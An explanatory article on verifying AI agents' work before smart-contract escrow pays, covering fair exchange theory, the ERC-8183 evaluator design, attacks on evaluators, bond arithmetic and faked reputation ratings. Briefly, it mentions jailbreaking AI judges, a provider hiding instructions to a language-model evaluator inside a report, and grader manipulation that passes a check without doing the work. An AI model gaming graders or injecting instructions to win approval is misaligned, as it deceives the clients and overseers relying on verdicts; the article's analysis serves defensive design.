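# Verifying an AI agent's work before escrow releases payment

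## Escrow and the problem of judging finished work

Escrow is an arrangement in which neither party to a deal holds the payment until a stated condition is met. House buyers and freelance marketplaces use it. Software developers are now building versions for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that can pursue a task over many steps, use other software and spend money. One agent, the client, hires another, the provider, to do a job. The client's money is held in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. The contract pays the provider when the provider has finished the job.

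The difficulty with escrow is deciding when the provider has finished. A smart contract can count money and check signatures, but it can't tell whether a report is any good. The verdict has to come from elsewhere, and existing systems differ mostly in its source: a single named evaluator, a set of tests, a mathematical proof, a paid jury, a vote, or another language model. All of these sometimes produce wrong verdicts, and when payment depends on the verdict, someone has a reason to encourage errors.

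A client with a messy table of data might lock 100 USDC (a digital token that tracks the US dollar) in a contract to pay for a cleaned dataset and a two-page report on what the data show. The dataset must match a schema, a written list of the columns and the kind of value each may hold. Storing these deliverables on a blockchain would be expensive, so the provider keeps them elsewhere and records only a hash of each file there, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

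### Who goes first

Without escrow, one side has to go first. If the client pays up front, the provider can keep the 100 USDC and send nothing. If the provider sends the files first, the client can keep them and not pay. A parcel can be taken back, but Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that the seller of a digital service has no effective way to make the recipient return it without keeping a private copy. Exchanging the files and payment at the same instant would solve the problem, but a file crosses a network bit by bit, and either side can stop partway.

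Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem, and they have a definition of what solving it would take. Each party starts with an item and a description of the item it wants in return. A verification function takes an item and a description and returns "true" only if they match. A protocol then has to meet three requirements:

1. Effectiveness: if both parties follow the rules, neither wants to back out and both items match their descriptions, each party ends up with the other's item.
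2. Termination: a party that follows the rules eventually reaches either success or an abort.
3. Fairness: if someone cheats, or an item does not match, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

Two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls this "a foundational truth" and credits it to Pagnia and Gärtner (1999), but Pagnia and colleagues trace the formal proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980.

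Suppose a client and a provider had a perfectly fair protocol that needed no outside help. It would consist of rounds, each a message from the client to the provider and a message back. Since the protocol ends, there is some round *n* in which the client first has enough to use the work. The provider, who distrusts the client, would take part in round *n* only if it had already secured the payment in an earlier round. But then it could have walked away with the payment before round *n*, leaving the client without usable work, so the protocol was not fair.

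Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar impossibility for synchronous systems, where messages arrive within known time limits. Even there, no solution exists unless the parties can identify some process that all of them trust from the start. The root of the problem is therefore not slow networks, where a party that hears nothing cannot tell a delay from a theft. By contrast, a preprint, *Two Party Fair Exchange*, constructs a scheme that satisfies "a notion of Strong Fairness" with no third party, though this result may depend heavily on how it defines strong fairness. The scheme is also for swapping secret data, and even a perfect swap would leave the client unsure whether the report was worth buying.

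The theorem calls for a third party that both sides trust, but this need not be a person or a company. Pagnia and colleagues name two properties that seem to matter in such a party: trustworthiness, meaning both sides know which protocol it runs, and availability, meaning it will eventually respond. A smart contract fits both criteria well, because anyone can read its code and the blockchain keeps running it whether or not its author is still around. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes the program taking over the third party's role so that nobody has to trust a single entity. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) notes that the contract can manage the whole exchange when both items are tokens on the same blockchain.

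The 100 USDC is on the blockchain, but the dataset is not. Protocols for selling files get around this by using evidence that a contract can process. According to *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022), one side typically submits a proof of successful transfer or of misbehaviour, and the contract forwards or returns the payment if the proof is valid. In *FairSwap*, Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust (2018) introduced a protocol in which the contract judges disputes between buyer and seller, and the buyer pays only for the correct file.

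Here, "correct" means only that the goods match their description. *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods*, by Ersoy, Genç and colleagues, observes that such schemes generally take this description to be a publicly known hash, which is no longer plausible when the buyer cannot trust the seller's description. A hash is also no use for specifying commissioned work in advance, because nobody can know the hash of a dataset that the provider has not cleaned yet. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) remarks that most academic work on replacing the third party with a contract has avoided the difficulty by considering only digital goods whose delivery a machine can determine.

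The definition of fair exchange takes the verification function for granted. Pagnia and colleagues call the checking of items against their descriptions an important but often neglected problem, and they suggest that two separate trusted machines could do the exchanging and the checking. A smart contract can do the exchanging, but there is still no trusted machine to do the checking. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) proposes doing without a mediator by having both sides lock up large deposits, after which the buyer inspects the goods and sends the contract a message of approval. This may discourage cheating, but it leaves the checking to the buyer.

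### What a contract cannot find out

A smart contract can use only what its own blockchain records. It cannot read a website or a file on someone's server, so the release condition, the event or evidence on which the escrow pays, has to come from outside. Any channel that supplies this outside information is called an oracle, a word Bitcoin developers were already using in 2011, when Mike Hearn wrote that "Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions". Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes the oracle problem as a contradiction, because people build blockchains to avoid depending on trusted intermediaries but then need them to make the blockchains useful.

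Engineers have worked on the problem for over a decade without solving it. An early service called Oraclize used secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to show that data came from a particular source and that nobody had altered it on the way, but the data could still be false. Another early design, Orisi, relied on several reporters, but they could collude, or one person could pose as all of them (a Sybil attack). Later systems paid reporters to be honest. Caldarelli argues that the underlying difficulty is epistemological. A blockchain can guarantee that a record stays as someone wrote it, but not that the record was true to begin with.

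The evaluator is whoever gives the verdict on the work, whether a person, an agent or another contract. If the evaluator is wrong one time in ten, the escrow pays or refunds wrongly one time in ten, even if its code is flawless. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) opens its study of agent markets with a case in which the escrow works as designed and releases the money on an authorised approval, but the approval is little evidence that the work satisfied the task.

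Prices, which many oracles report, are much easier to import than some other outside facts. A token's price exists before the contract needs it, several exchanges publish it, and a reporter whose figure is far off is easy to spot. Averaging over time smooths out many sudden spikes. Caldarelli cautions that an outlier may be right and an average may be wrong, and cites incidents at Compound and dYdX, two platforms for lending and trading tokens, as examples of what a bad price can do. Still, comparing and averaging reported prices is often good enough.

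Unlike a price, the quality of a provider's two-page report isn't available from an exchange. Nobody knows it until someone has read the report, and there is no existing group of observers whose answers the client could average. The client could pay a group to read it, but a 100 USDC job is too small to fund many careful readers. Those readers would also need criteria for judging the report, which people who report prices do not need.

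Unlike a price oracle, the evaluator of a report can examine what it is judging, and it can compute the file's hash to confirm that it has the same file the provider submitted. But the contract's records don't show whether the evaluator examined the file honestly, competently, or at all.

### Four questions about one job

How much this matters depends on the work. Sun and colleagues divide tasks into objective ones, which have an acceptance rule that a program can apply, and subjective ones, which require judgement. "Checkable" is perhaps a better word than "objective", since the parties must fix a rule in advance and a program must be able to test the result against it. Their standard example is sorting a list, where the output must be in order and contain exactly the elements of the input. Both conditions are necessary, since an empty list would meet the first even when the input was not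 empty.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses two scales where Sun and colleagues use one. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, and subjectivity is how far success is a matter of preference. The two often go together, but not always. The cause of a factory fire is a matter of fact, yet checking whether a report has identified it correctly might take months. Most readers could say in a minute whether the report's prose is pleasant, although that is a matter of taste. An escrow has trouble with both questions, because checking the cause of the fire costs too much and two honest evaluators may disagree about the prose.

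In the 100 USDC job, most of the dataset can be checked, but little of the report can. Even the question "did the provider do the work?" contains several questions, and people use "verified" for the answer to any of them.

A hash on the blockchain shows that the provider committed to some file by a certain time. It does not prove delivery, because the file could be random noise, whose hash looks like any other, or the client may have been unable to download it. Lateness is also hard to settle. Pagnia and colleagues note that only the receiver knows when an item really arrived, so even a trusted third party cannot decide whether a delay made it useless.

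Whether the provider ran the agreed program matters if the client paid for a particular model or cleaning script and the provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Ways to check include re-execution (running the same computation again to see whether the result matches) and cryptographic proofs. But running a poor script faithfully still produces a poor dataset. To paraphrase Sun and colleagues, a proof of execution shows that the work conforms only if the statement it proves includes the agreed acceptance condition.

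How easily a result can be checked against the written terms depends on how specific those terms are. For the dataset, a program can compare every column with the schema in seconds, but if the schema lists only names and types, the program will also pass a table of invented rows. For the report, "two pages" is easy to check, but "what the data show" is hardly specific enough to check. Pagnia and colleagues described the same problem with software whose sellers promised "high performance". They concluded that a complete formal description is often impossible to write and in most other cases very costly.

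Work can meet the agreed terms and still not be what the client wanted. Suppose the client hoped to learn why its sales fell in the spring, but the terms did not mention the spring, and the agent delivers a two-page report giving the average of every column. Economists call an agreement that does not provide for every case that may arise an incomplete contract, and a one-line job description is an extreme example.

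A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others. A provider can run exactly the agreed program and still fail to meet the terms. It can also ignore the agreed program and deliver just what the client hoped for, in which case an escrow that requires proof of execution will withhold payment.

### Two ways to be wrong

That last case is a false refusal, in which the escrow withholds payment for work that meets the agreement. The test is the agreement rather than the client's real requirements because the evaluator has only the agreement to go on. A false approval is the opposite error, in which the escrow pays for work that fails the agreement. A contract can avoid every false approval by never paying, or every false refusal by always paying, but it is hard to keep both errors rare at once.

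A little arithmetic shows how low. Suppose that honest work costs the provider 80 of the 100 USDC and that junk costs nothing to produce. Let α be the chance that the evaluator approves junk and β the chance that it refuses good work. On average, honest work earns 100(1 − β) − 80 and junk earns 100α. Honest work is the better business only if

α + β < 0.2.

For honest work to earn more than fraud, the two error rates must add up to less than the provider's profit margin, 1 − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of honest work and *p* is the price. In this example, an evaluator that errs 10% of the time in each direction leaves the honest provider and the fraud each earning 10 USDC on average. This calculation leaves out reputation and deposits, which plausibly explains why so many designs add them.

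Errors in the check will not be random, because both the buyer and the seller can manipulate it. Pagnia and colleagues describe a trick for each. In the first, a buyer wants a text containing certain keywords and writes a routine that scans for them. The seller, who gets to inspect the routine to make sure it is harmless, assembles an arbitrary text that contains those keywords. This is grader manipulation, which means getting a passing verdict by exploiting the check instead of doing the work. In the second, the buyer's routine sends the buyer a copy of the item and then returns "false", so the buyer gets the item without paying. Any client who has seen the work gains from falsely refusing it, because nobody can take a file back.

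Sun and colleagues split the requirement into soundness and completeness. Soundness limits the acceptance of work that does not conform. Completeness gives an honest provider a way to get conforming work accepted within the job's limits of time and cost. They assessed 12 systems and standards for agent commerce and found none that fully supported either property. Seven partly supported soundness and five did not support it. Four partly supported completeness, four did not support it, and it did not apply to the other four.

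Time belongs in the definition because a correct verdict can still arrive too late. In the sorting job that Sun and colleagues use as a reference, the contract must receive the acceptance by time 12 and finish paying by time 16. If the evaluator's verdict takes 10 units of time to travel from one blockchain to another, it must be ready by time 2.

If an evaluator never answers, the contract falls back on a default that determines who bears the loss. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for agent jobs, the client gets its money back once the job expires, so silence has the same effect as a rejection. Tomašev and colleagues prefer to treat the work as successful unless the client objects in time. An attacker can exploit either default without deceiving anyone, by keeping the evaluator or the client from responding.

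### AI judges between agents

Google DeepMind researchers have now twice proposed that automated verdicts should release payments between agents. The first paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), is mainly about the possibility that many agents of limited ability, by trading skills, could add up to a generally intelligent system that no one company built or tested. The researchers want such agents to trade inside controlled markets that use smart contracts. A contract would encode the price of a task and its constraints, such as a cap on computing resources or a ban on accessing certain data. A failed check would block the payment and trigger oversight.

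For complex work, they accept that a contract cannot assess meaning. They propose using an AI judge as the oracle. It receives the output and the contract's constraints and returns pass or fail, and the contract acts on the verdict. They add in a footnote that the judges will need protection from manipulation and jailbreaking (inputs that get a model to drop its rules), and that independent bodies should provide the judges and assess their performance strictly. This is sensible, but it shifts trust to those bodies rather than removing the need for it. Caldarelli takes much the same view of AI in oracles generally, arguing that it can help with filtering and inference but cannot replace the trust assumptions.

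The second paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), starts at an earlier stage, when the client divides up the job. Tomašev and colleagues describe "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting it until each piece suits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The check might be an inspection by the client, a third-party audit, a cryptographic proof, or a game in which several agents give verdicts and those in the majority earn a reward. The contract holds the money and pays when the client or an authorised third party signs an approval.

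The proposal also covers cases where the check fails. The provider posts a stake, which is money deposited as security for honest conduct. The client can dispute the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. If no algorithm can settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the funds. An error discovered after that period affects only the provider's reputation. The proposal also says the contract should protect the provider as rigorously as the client, with compensation if the client cancels. It lists false reports of failure, made by a client to damage a competitor, as one possible attack.

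Both papers offer designs without trial results, so they can only be judged on their reasoning. Contract-first decomposition is the more useful idea of the two, and the 100 USDC job is a fair test of it. The dataset is easy to divide into checks on columns, types and row counts. Some of the report can be checked this way too, since a program can count the pages and recompute every figure in the text from the dataset. But decomposition doesn't help to judge whether the provider chose the figures that matter, because splitting that question produces smaller questions of the same kind. For highly subjective tasks (their example is a compelling logo), Tomašev and colleagues expect that a human will typically have to say what is wanted over several rounds of feedback. An escrow that accepts a single pass or fail doesn't allow for those rounds, so a client holding a decent first draft must either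 pay for it as it stands or refuse it.

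## ERC-8183 and Virtuals: one named evaluator decides

The simplest way to decide whether a provider has earned its payment is to name one evaluator in advance and have the contract act on the evaluator's verdict. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts. Any developer can adopt its functions and rules, so agents written by strangers can use the same kind of escrow. The proposal is dated 25 February 2026, and its page was still labelled "Draft" in late November.

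The design of ERC-8183 grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) of Virtuals, a platform where people create AI agents and buy shares in them. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases in ACP. The agents agree on terms and sign them, the payment and the deliverable go into escrow, an evaluator agent compares the deliverable with the terms, and the escrow then releases or returns the money. According to the paper, the people behind ERC-8183 justified it by pointing to more than $3 million of trade between agents on Virtuals without any escrow or verification. Nobody has audited that figure, and it is hard to reconcile with a protocol whose second phase is escrow. Perhaps many agents on the platform traded without going through all four phases.

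ERC-8183 keeps ACP's three roles of client, provider and evaluator, but its contract holds only the payment. The deliverable is stored elsewhere, and the provider records a 32-byte reference to it. The client may therefore be able to read the work before the evaluator decides, depending on how the parties share the files.

### Six states

A job is always in one of six states, and each state limits who can do what.

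| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Open | The client or the provider sets the price. The client then pays in the money or cancels. |
| Funded | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job. After the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund. |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects. After the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund. |
| Completed | Nothing. The provider has the money, less any fees. |
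| Rejected | Nothing. The client has its money back. |
| Expired | Nothing. The client has its money back. |

The client creates the job by writing a description, setting the expiry time and naming the evaluator. It can choose the provider later, for example after collecting bids. Once the client has paid into escrow, it can no longer withdraw the money on its own. After the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. The evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons but doesn't have to. It cannot release only part of the payment or send the work back for correction.

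Crapis and colleagues argue that this protects a provider who has started work, because the client cannot take the money back. That is true when the evaluator is someone else, but a client may name itself as evaluator, and an evaluator can reject a job in the Funded state, before the provider has submitted anything. A client in both roles can cancel while the provider is halfway through cleaning the dataset, or wait for the finished files and reject them.

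The evaluator can also be another smart contract, which might check a mathematical proof or count a committee's votes. The standard requires a single address to deliver the verdict, but whoever sets up that address decides how the verdict is reached, so the standard doesn't force anyone to rely on one person's opinion.

The standard's sample code differs from its text in a few places that affect payment. The text allows either party to set the price and requires the client to state the expected price when paying, so that nobody can raise it at the last moment. In the code, only the provider can set the price, and the payment function doesn't check it against what the client expects. The code also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, even while the contract holds clients' money, so both sides have to trust the administrator not to change the rules.

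The text mentions only an optional fee for the platform, but the code also adds one for the evaluator, paid only on approval. With a 5% fee, an evaluator would earn 5 USDC for approving the 100 USDC job and nothing for rejecting it, even if it had read every page. An evaluator that wanted to maximise its income would therefore approve every job.

### What silence costs

Suppose the client funds the 100 USDC job and sets it to expire in a week. The provider spends 80 USDC on the work and submits it on the fifth day, but the evaluator does nothing. At the end of the week, anyone can call the refund function, and the client gets its 100 USDC back. The provider has lost 80 USDC, and if the client could open the files, it has a clean dataset and a report for free. The provider cannot appeal, because under the standard "reject/expire is final".

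The evaluator doesn't need to have agreed to the job. When a client creates a job, the sample code checks only that the evaluator's address is not blank. A dishonest client could name an address that nobody controls, collect the work and wait for the refund. The client also sets the expiry time, and submitting work does not extend it. If the provider submits an hour before the deadline, the evaluator has an hour to review the work.

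The client can also get the same result with a hook, an optional extra contract that runs before and after most steps of a job and can block them. The client chooses the hook, though in the sample code an administrator must first have put it on an approved list. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to use audited hooks, and they made sure that no hook can block a refund, so the client's money doesn't get stuck. The provider has no equivalent protection if the client picks a hook that blocks every approval.

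Sun and colleagues found that neither ACP nor ERC-8183 gives an honest provider a dependable route to acceptance. In both, the evaluator controls the only route and can decline to use it. The proposed reputation system also puts little pressure on an evaluator who doesn't respond. Crapis and colleagues suggest that an expired job might count slightly against the client, for not evaluating, or against the provider, for not submitting, but they suggest no mark against a separate evaluator who failed to answer.

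In a discussion of *ERC-8183* on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers debate proposed standards, one commenter argued for reversing the default so that settlement is the normal outcome, since disputes should be rare in a healthy market. Tomašev and colleagues prefer the same rule. Another commenter asked for a way to return a rejected job to the Funded state, so that the provider could fix a small fault or someone else could try. This would suit the two-page report better than a single final verdict. The current text includes neither change.

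### Testing the escrow

Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified sample escrow on a private copy of Ethereum's software to see how much depends on the evaluator. They used four jobs with indisputable answers. Each job required the provider to compute the hash of a complete document, between about 5,600 and 42,000 bytes long, and a separate program computed the correct hash.

Sun and colleagues scripted seven cases for each document, all set before the expiry time. In four, the work was good, and the evaluator approved it normally, approved it twice, rejected it or stayed silent. In the other three, the work was bad because the hash was wrong, the input did not match or someone had replaced the submission. They ran the resulting 16 good cases and 12 bad ones under three arrangements. In the first, a named address gave the verdict, as in the basic standard. In the second, a contract recomputed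 the hash and decided by the result, but only the evaluator's operator could start the check. The third used the same check but let the provider start it too.

| Who decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| A named address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

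These cases are constructed, so they don't measure how often real evaluators go wrong. The named address paid for all the bad work because the script had it approve all of it. The experiment shows that nothing in the escrow stops such an approval, and that two separate fixes are necessary. Making the verdict depend on a correct program ended the false approvals, but no additional honest providers got paid, because an operator who didn't want to pay could still not run the program. Honest providers were paid every time only when they could start the check themselves.

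In a second experiment, eight real language models acted as providers. Each attempted eight hashing jobs, and all 64 attempts computed the right answer. Nine answers were in the wrong format, eight of them from one small model. Strict rules would have refunded those jobs, which would have been false refusals without any dishonesty. Sun and colleagues then corrected the formatting and tampered with the jobs by swapping the evidence about the input or replacing the submitted hash. The named address paid in all 128 tampered cases, and the program that providers could start paid in none. When the operator stayed silent, the named address paid for none of the 64 correct answers, while the program paid for all of them.

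In the sample code, expiry allows a refund but doesn't trigger it. A late approval still goes through until someone requests the refund, and in the experiments the named address released payment in 8 of 12 late cases. After the deadline, the outcome can depend on whether the evaluator's or the client's transaction is processed first.

Checking the work inside the contract is expensive. A plain approval used about 82,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for. Checking a hash used between 248,000 and 1.7 million units, depending on the length of the document. Each additional byte added about 40 units. At this rate, sending and checking a 10-megabyte dataset would use some 400 million units, about 5,000 times as much as a plain approval.

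The repair also works only where a program can check whether the work is good. Only the named evaluator can approve the two-page report, so if it doesn't respond, the provider has no way within the rules to get paid.

### What an approval on the ledger proves

A blockchain keeps a permanent public record of who approved which job. Sun and colleagues prove that this cannot serve as a record of good work unless it contains more than ERC-8183 requires.

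Analysis of a job's record alone cannot always distinguish a proper approval from a wrongful one. The standard does not require the reference to a deliverable to be a hash of the file. It could be an identifier under which the provider is free to store anything. Two jobs can therefore have the same description, price, deliverable reference and approval by the same evaluator, even if one deliverable is an excellent report and the other is a page of filler. Someone who has only the records must give the same answer about both jobs, and will be wrong about one of them.

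Using a hash as the reference ties the record to one particular file, so anyone who has the dataset and the schema can later check whether the evaluator was right. For the report, the hash proves only which words the evaluator approved.

Collusion between the provider and the evaluator affects any reputation system that counts finished jobs. Crapis and colleagues recommend treating a completed job as a positive signal about the provider, and optionally about the evaluator, so each fraud the two complete together can improve both their records. A contributor to the same forum discussion described the extreme case, in which one person controls both addresses. The job completes, the money goes to the provider, the client gets nothing, and the public record looks normal.

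### Bribes, false identities and collusion

Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt an evaluator:

- Bribery: the provider pays the evaluator privately to approve bad work.
- Sybil identities: an attacker registers many evaluators, so that a client choosing from the pool is likely to pick one of them.
- Collusion: the same party runs both the provider and the evaluator.
- Substitution: the attacker sees a transaction that is about to assign an evaluator and gets in ahead of it to insert another.

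These are scenarios rather than reported incidents. Mao and colleagues examine 12 kinds of attack and consider colluding evaluators draining escrow one of the more speculative, because they found little direct evidence for it.

The list also applies unevenly to ERC-8183. In the basic standard, the client names the evaluator in the same transaction that creates the job, and nobody can change it afterwards, so there is little opportunity for substitution. Substitution becomes a danger when a marketplace adds a separate step for assigning evaluators. False identities matter if clients choose from a list of evaluators or rely on ratings. Bribery is possible without these additions, and so is collusion if the client can be led to pick the wrong evaluator. Requiring the provider and evaluator to have different addresses would be easy to enforce but nearly useless, since one person can have any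 number of addresses.

Mao and colleagues suggest several defences, including random selection, monitoring for unusual approval patterns, and bonds, which are stakes that an evaluator loses if someone shows that it approved bad work. Sun and colleagues work out how large the bond has to be. Let *g* be what the provider gains from a false approval, *t* the number of approvals needed to release the money, *b* the bond that each evaluator posts, and *q* the chance that an evaluator who votes falsely loses the bond.

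1. A false vote costs an evaluator *qb* on average, so it will not accept a bribe smaller than that.
2. The provider needs *t* false votes, which cost at least *tqb* altogether.
3. The attack loses money if *tqb* is greater than *g*, which means that

b > g/(tq).

For the 100 USDC job, a provider who submits junk gains up to 100 USDC. Suppose that one false vote in five leads to a penalty, so *q* is 0.2. If one approval releases the money, the evaluator must post more than 500 USDC, five times the value of the job. If three approvals are necessary, each evaluator must post more than about 167 USDC. (Sun and colleagues prove the result for committees that need more than one approval but not everyone's. The figure for a single evaluator applies the same arithmetic.)

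Adding evaluators makes each bond smaller but doesn't reduce the total. Three bonds of about 167 USDC come to 500 USDC, and a committee of five in which three must approve would lock up about 833 USDC. Each job also needs its own bonds. An evaluator who backed ten jobs at once with the same 500 USDC could sell ten false approvals and lose only one bond.

Large bonds also burden honest evaluators. If an evaluator with 500 USDC at stake has a 1% chance of losing it by mistake on each job, it loses an average of 5 USDC per job, which would use up an entire 5% fee. Evaluators would have to charge more, but a job this small leaves little room for a higher fee.

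The greater difficulty is *q*. It could be close to 1 for the hashing jobs, since anyone can recompute the hash and prove that an approval was false. For the report, someone would have to prove that the evaluator did not honestly believe two mediocre pages met a vague description. Readers can disagree about that in good faith, and the ledger contains no evidence either way. If only one false vote in a hundred leads to a penalty, the bond for a single evaluator rises to 10,000 USDC, and if none does, no bond is large enough.

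A second panel could raise *q* by penalising any evaluator it disagrees with, but that would punish honest disagreement along with fraud, and the panel would also need a reason to be honest. Penalising only false approvals would encourage evaluators to reject anything doubtful, which would hurt providers. A bond also deters only evaluators who know they are voting falsely. If a provider can easily fool an evaluator, for instance by hiding instructions to a language model in the report, the bond does not make the trick any harder.

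### Would reputation do instead?

Crapis and colleagues recognise that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and they recommend staking or reputation for valuable jobs. Reputation ties up no money, and it could work for subjective tasks because clients would avoid an evaluator whose verdicts kept disappointing them.

An evaluator without a bond risks only its future business, so a provider can buy a false approval for whatever that business is worth, which is close to nothing for a newly created identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem for agents in general. In its model, an agent with a good reputation attracts more work, and at any point it can stay honest or cheat once, take the proceeds and start again from a worse position. Reputation keeps it honest only if it would lose more by starting again than it would gain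 by cheating.

If an evaluator makes a profit of 2 USDC per job and would lose 20 jobs' worth of trade while re-establishing itself under a new name, giving up the old name costs it 40 USDC. A provider who gains 100 USDC from a false approval can easily afford to cover that loss. A better reputation gives the evaluator more to lose, but it doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it also attracts bigger jobs, where a false approval is worth more.

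All of this assumes that the ratings are meaningful. ERC-8183 relies for them on ERC-8004, a companion standard with three public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026, with about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

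Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and flagging reviewers with a common source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base, the network on which Virtuals runs. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, since the method might also flag strangers who got their first tokens from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and labels on each, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. Removing the flagged feedback left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings.

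Faking a rating costs almost nothing. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a new account and rate it from there. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. For a typical agent with scores out of 100, one perfect rating was enough to lift the average to 90. The registry also accepts numbers far outside that range, so a single rating can ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

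At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no reference to a task. Sun and colleagues, several of whom also co-authored this study, examined a smaller set of feedback files on Ethereum and found no task or job identifier in any of the 219 they could read.

The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend anyone to rely on the raw average. They warn in the standard that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks, and they leave it to others to build better scores from the records. Xiong and colleagues also studied agents of every kind, few of which are likely to be escrow evaluators. Even so, an evaluator's rating in this registry would be as easy to fake as any other agent's. A filter that ignored feedback without proof of payment would help, but in May 2026 it would have discarded nearly all the feedback.

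The third registry, for validation, might have provided firmer evidence. Crapis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could post a proof of its check there, where a hook or another contract could read it before the escrow pays. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026. The registry also doesn't confirm what the checks it stores refer to. Sun and colleagues ran the sample ERC-8004 registries locally and submitted eight records meant to link a check to a task and a payment. The validation registry accepted all eight, although seven had missing or inconsistent links.

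### Evaluators in use

Developers have begun to run evaluators for ERC-8183, mostly on test networks, where the tokens have no value. One of them, posting as Bakugo32 on the forum, described a version in which the contract, not the client, chooses the evaluator. Evaluators post a stake and wait 24 hours, and the contract then picks one at random for each job, with larger stakes giving better odds. The stake and the wait make it harder to create many evaluators.

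Bakugo32 argues that this prevents clients from judging their own jobs and leaves collusion by the provider to chance. The second claim is right, but the first goes too far, because a client, like a provider, can stake under another address. Fraud may also be worthwhile even when it depends on chance. A provider who controls a tenth of the stake will judge its own work one time in ten. On the 100 USDC job, honest work pays better than junk only up to a certain combined error rate, and this self-judging alone uses up half of it. The trial also could not show whether stakes deter anyone, because a website gave away the test tokens.

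Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes an option in which the single evaluator is one company's central service, which uses a language model to score each deliverable from 0 to 10 on qualities such as relevance and accuracy. The escrow pays the provider if the score is above a threshold and refunds the client if it is lower. On the forum, a team that had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that the evaluator was "where the real complexity lives", and that building a reliable one for subjective tasks had taken many attempts. Many people who praised the evaluator's role in that discussion were building or selling evaluators, so their praise deserves some caution, but this team was describing its own difficulties.

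Use of ERC-8183 beyond test networks is harder to gauge. One implementer welcomed another developer's system as the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of", and BNB Chain has its own version. Mao and colleagues describe the ACP and ERC-8183 design as live on Virtuals but largely confined to it in early 2026. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues measured how often evaluators on Virtuals approve work, how long they take, or how many are independent of the agents they judge. Those figures would be better evidence of the danger of a single evaluator than scripted attacks are.

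The standard may still change. In *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, the cryptocurrency company OKX announced that it was joining as a co-author and would add features from its own payment system. OKX says the standard covers how agents resolve disputes, but the current text expressly does not, and the standard's page still lists only the original four authors. Several implementers on the forum have agreed to keep the verdict a plain yes or no and to combine different checks before the verdict reaches the contract. This keeps the escrow simple, but a client or provider has to look outside the contract to find out what a verdict was based on.

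An early test verdict shows why they should look. In April 2026 the operators of a service called Agent Health Monitor reported their first live evaluation on a test network. The provider scored 58, a grade of D, and the evaluator rejected the job. The operators had earlier said that their evaluator looks up a grade for the provider's blockchain address, based partly on its wallet's history and solvency. If it did so here, the provider was refused payment because of its wallet, regardless of the quality of its work.

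## Acceptance tests and proofs written into the contract

An escrow does not need an evaluator if the contract names a test in advance and pays any provider whose work passes it. This removes the risk that an evaluator takes a bribe or blocks payment by not responding. Providers can also run the test before submitting, so an honest one knows whether its work will pass.

A published acceptance test gives the same result every time, whereas a careless evaluator might approve a junk dataset one day and reject it the next. A dishonest provider can therefore confirm in private that a junk dataset passes, then submit it without risk. The arrangement works only if the client can describe what it wants so precisely that nothing else passes.

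### Qualities that nobody can prove

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, who developed the theory of incomplete contracts in the 1980s and 1990s, gave one reason why clients often can't do this. They distinguished what the two parties can observe from what they can prove to an outsider, such as a court. A client and a provider may both know that a report is lazy but have no evidence that would persuade a judge. Nobody could then enforce a term requiring a thoughtful report. A smart contract is even more limited than a court because it can't hear an expert witness.

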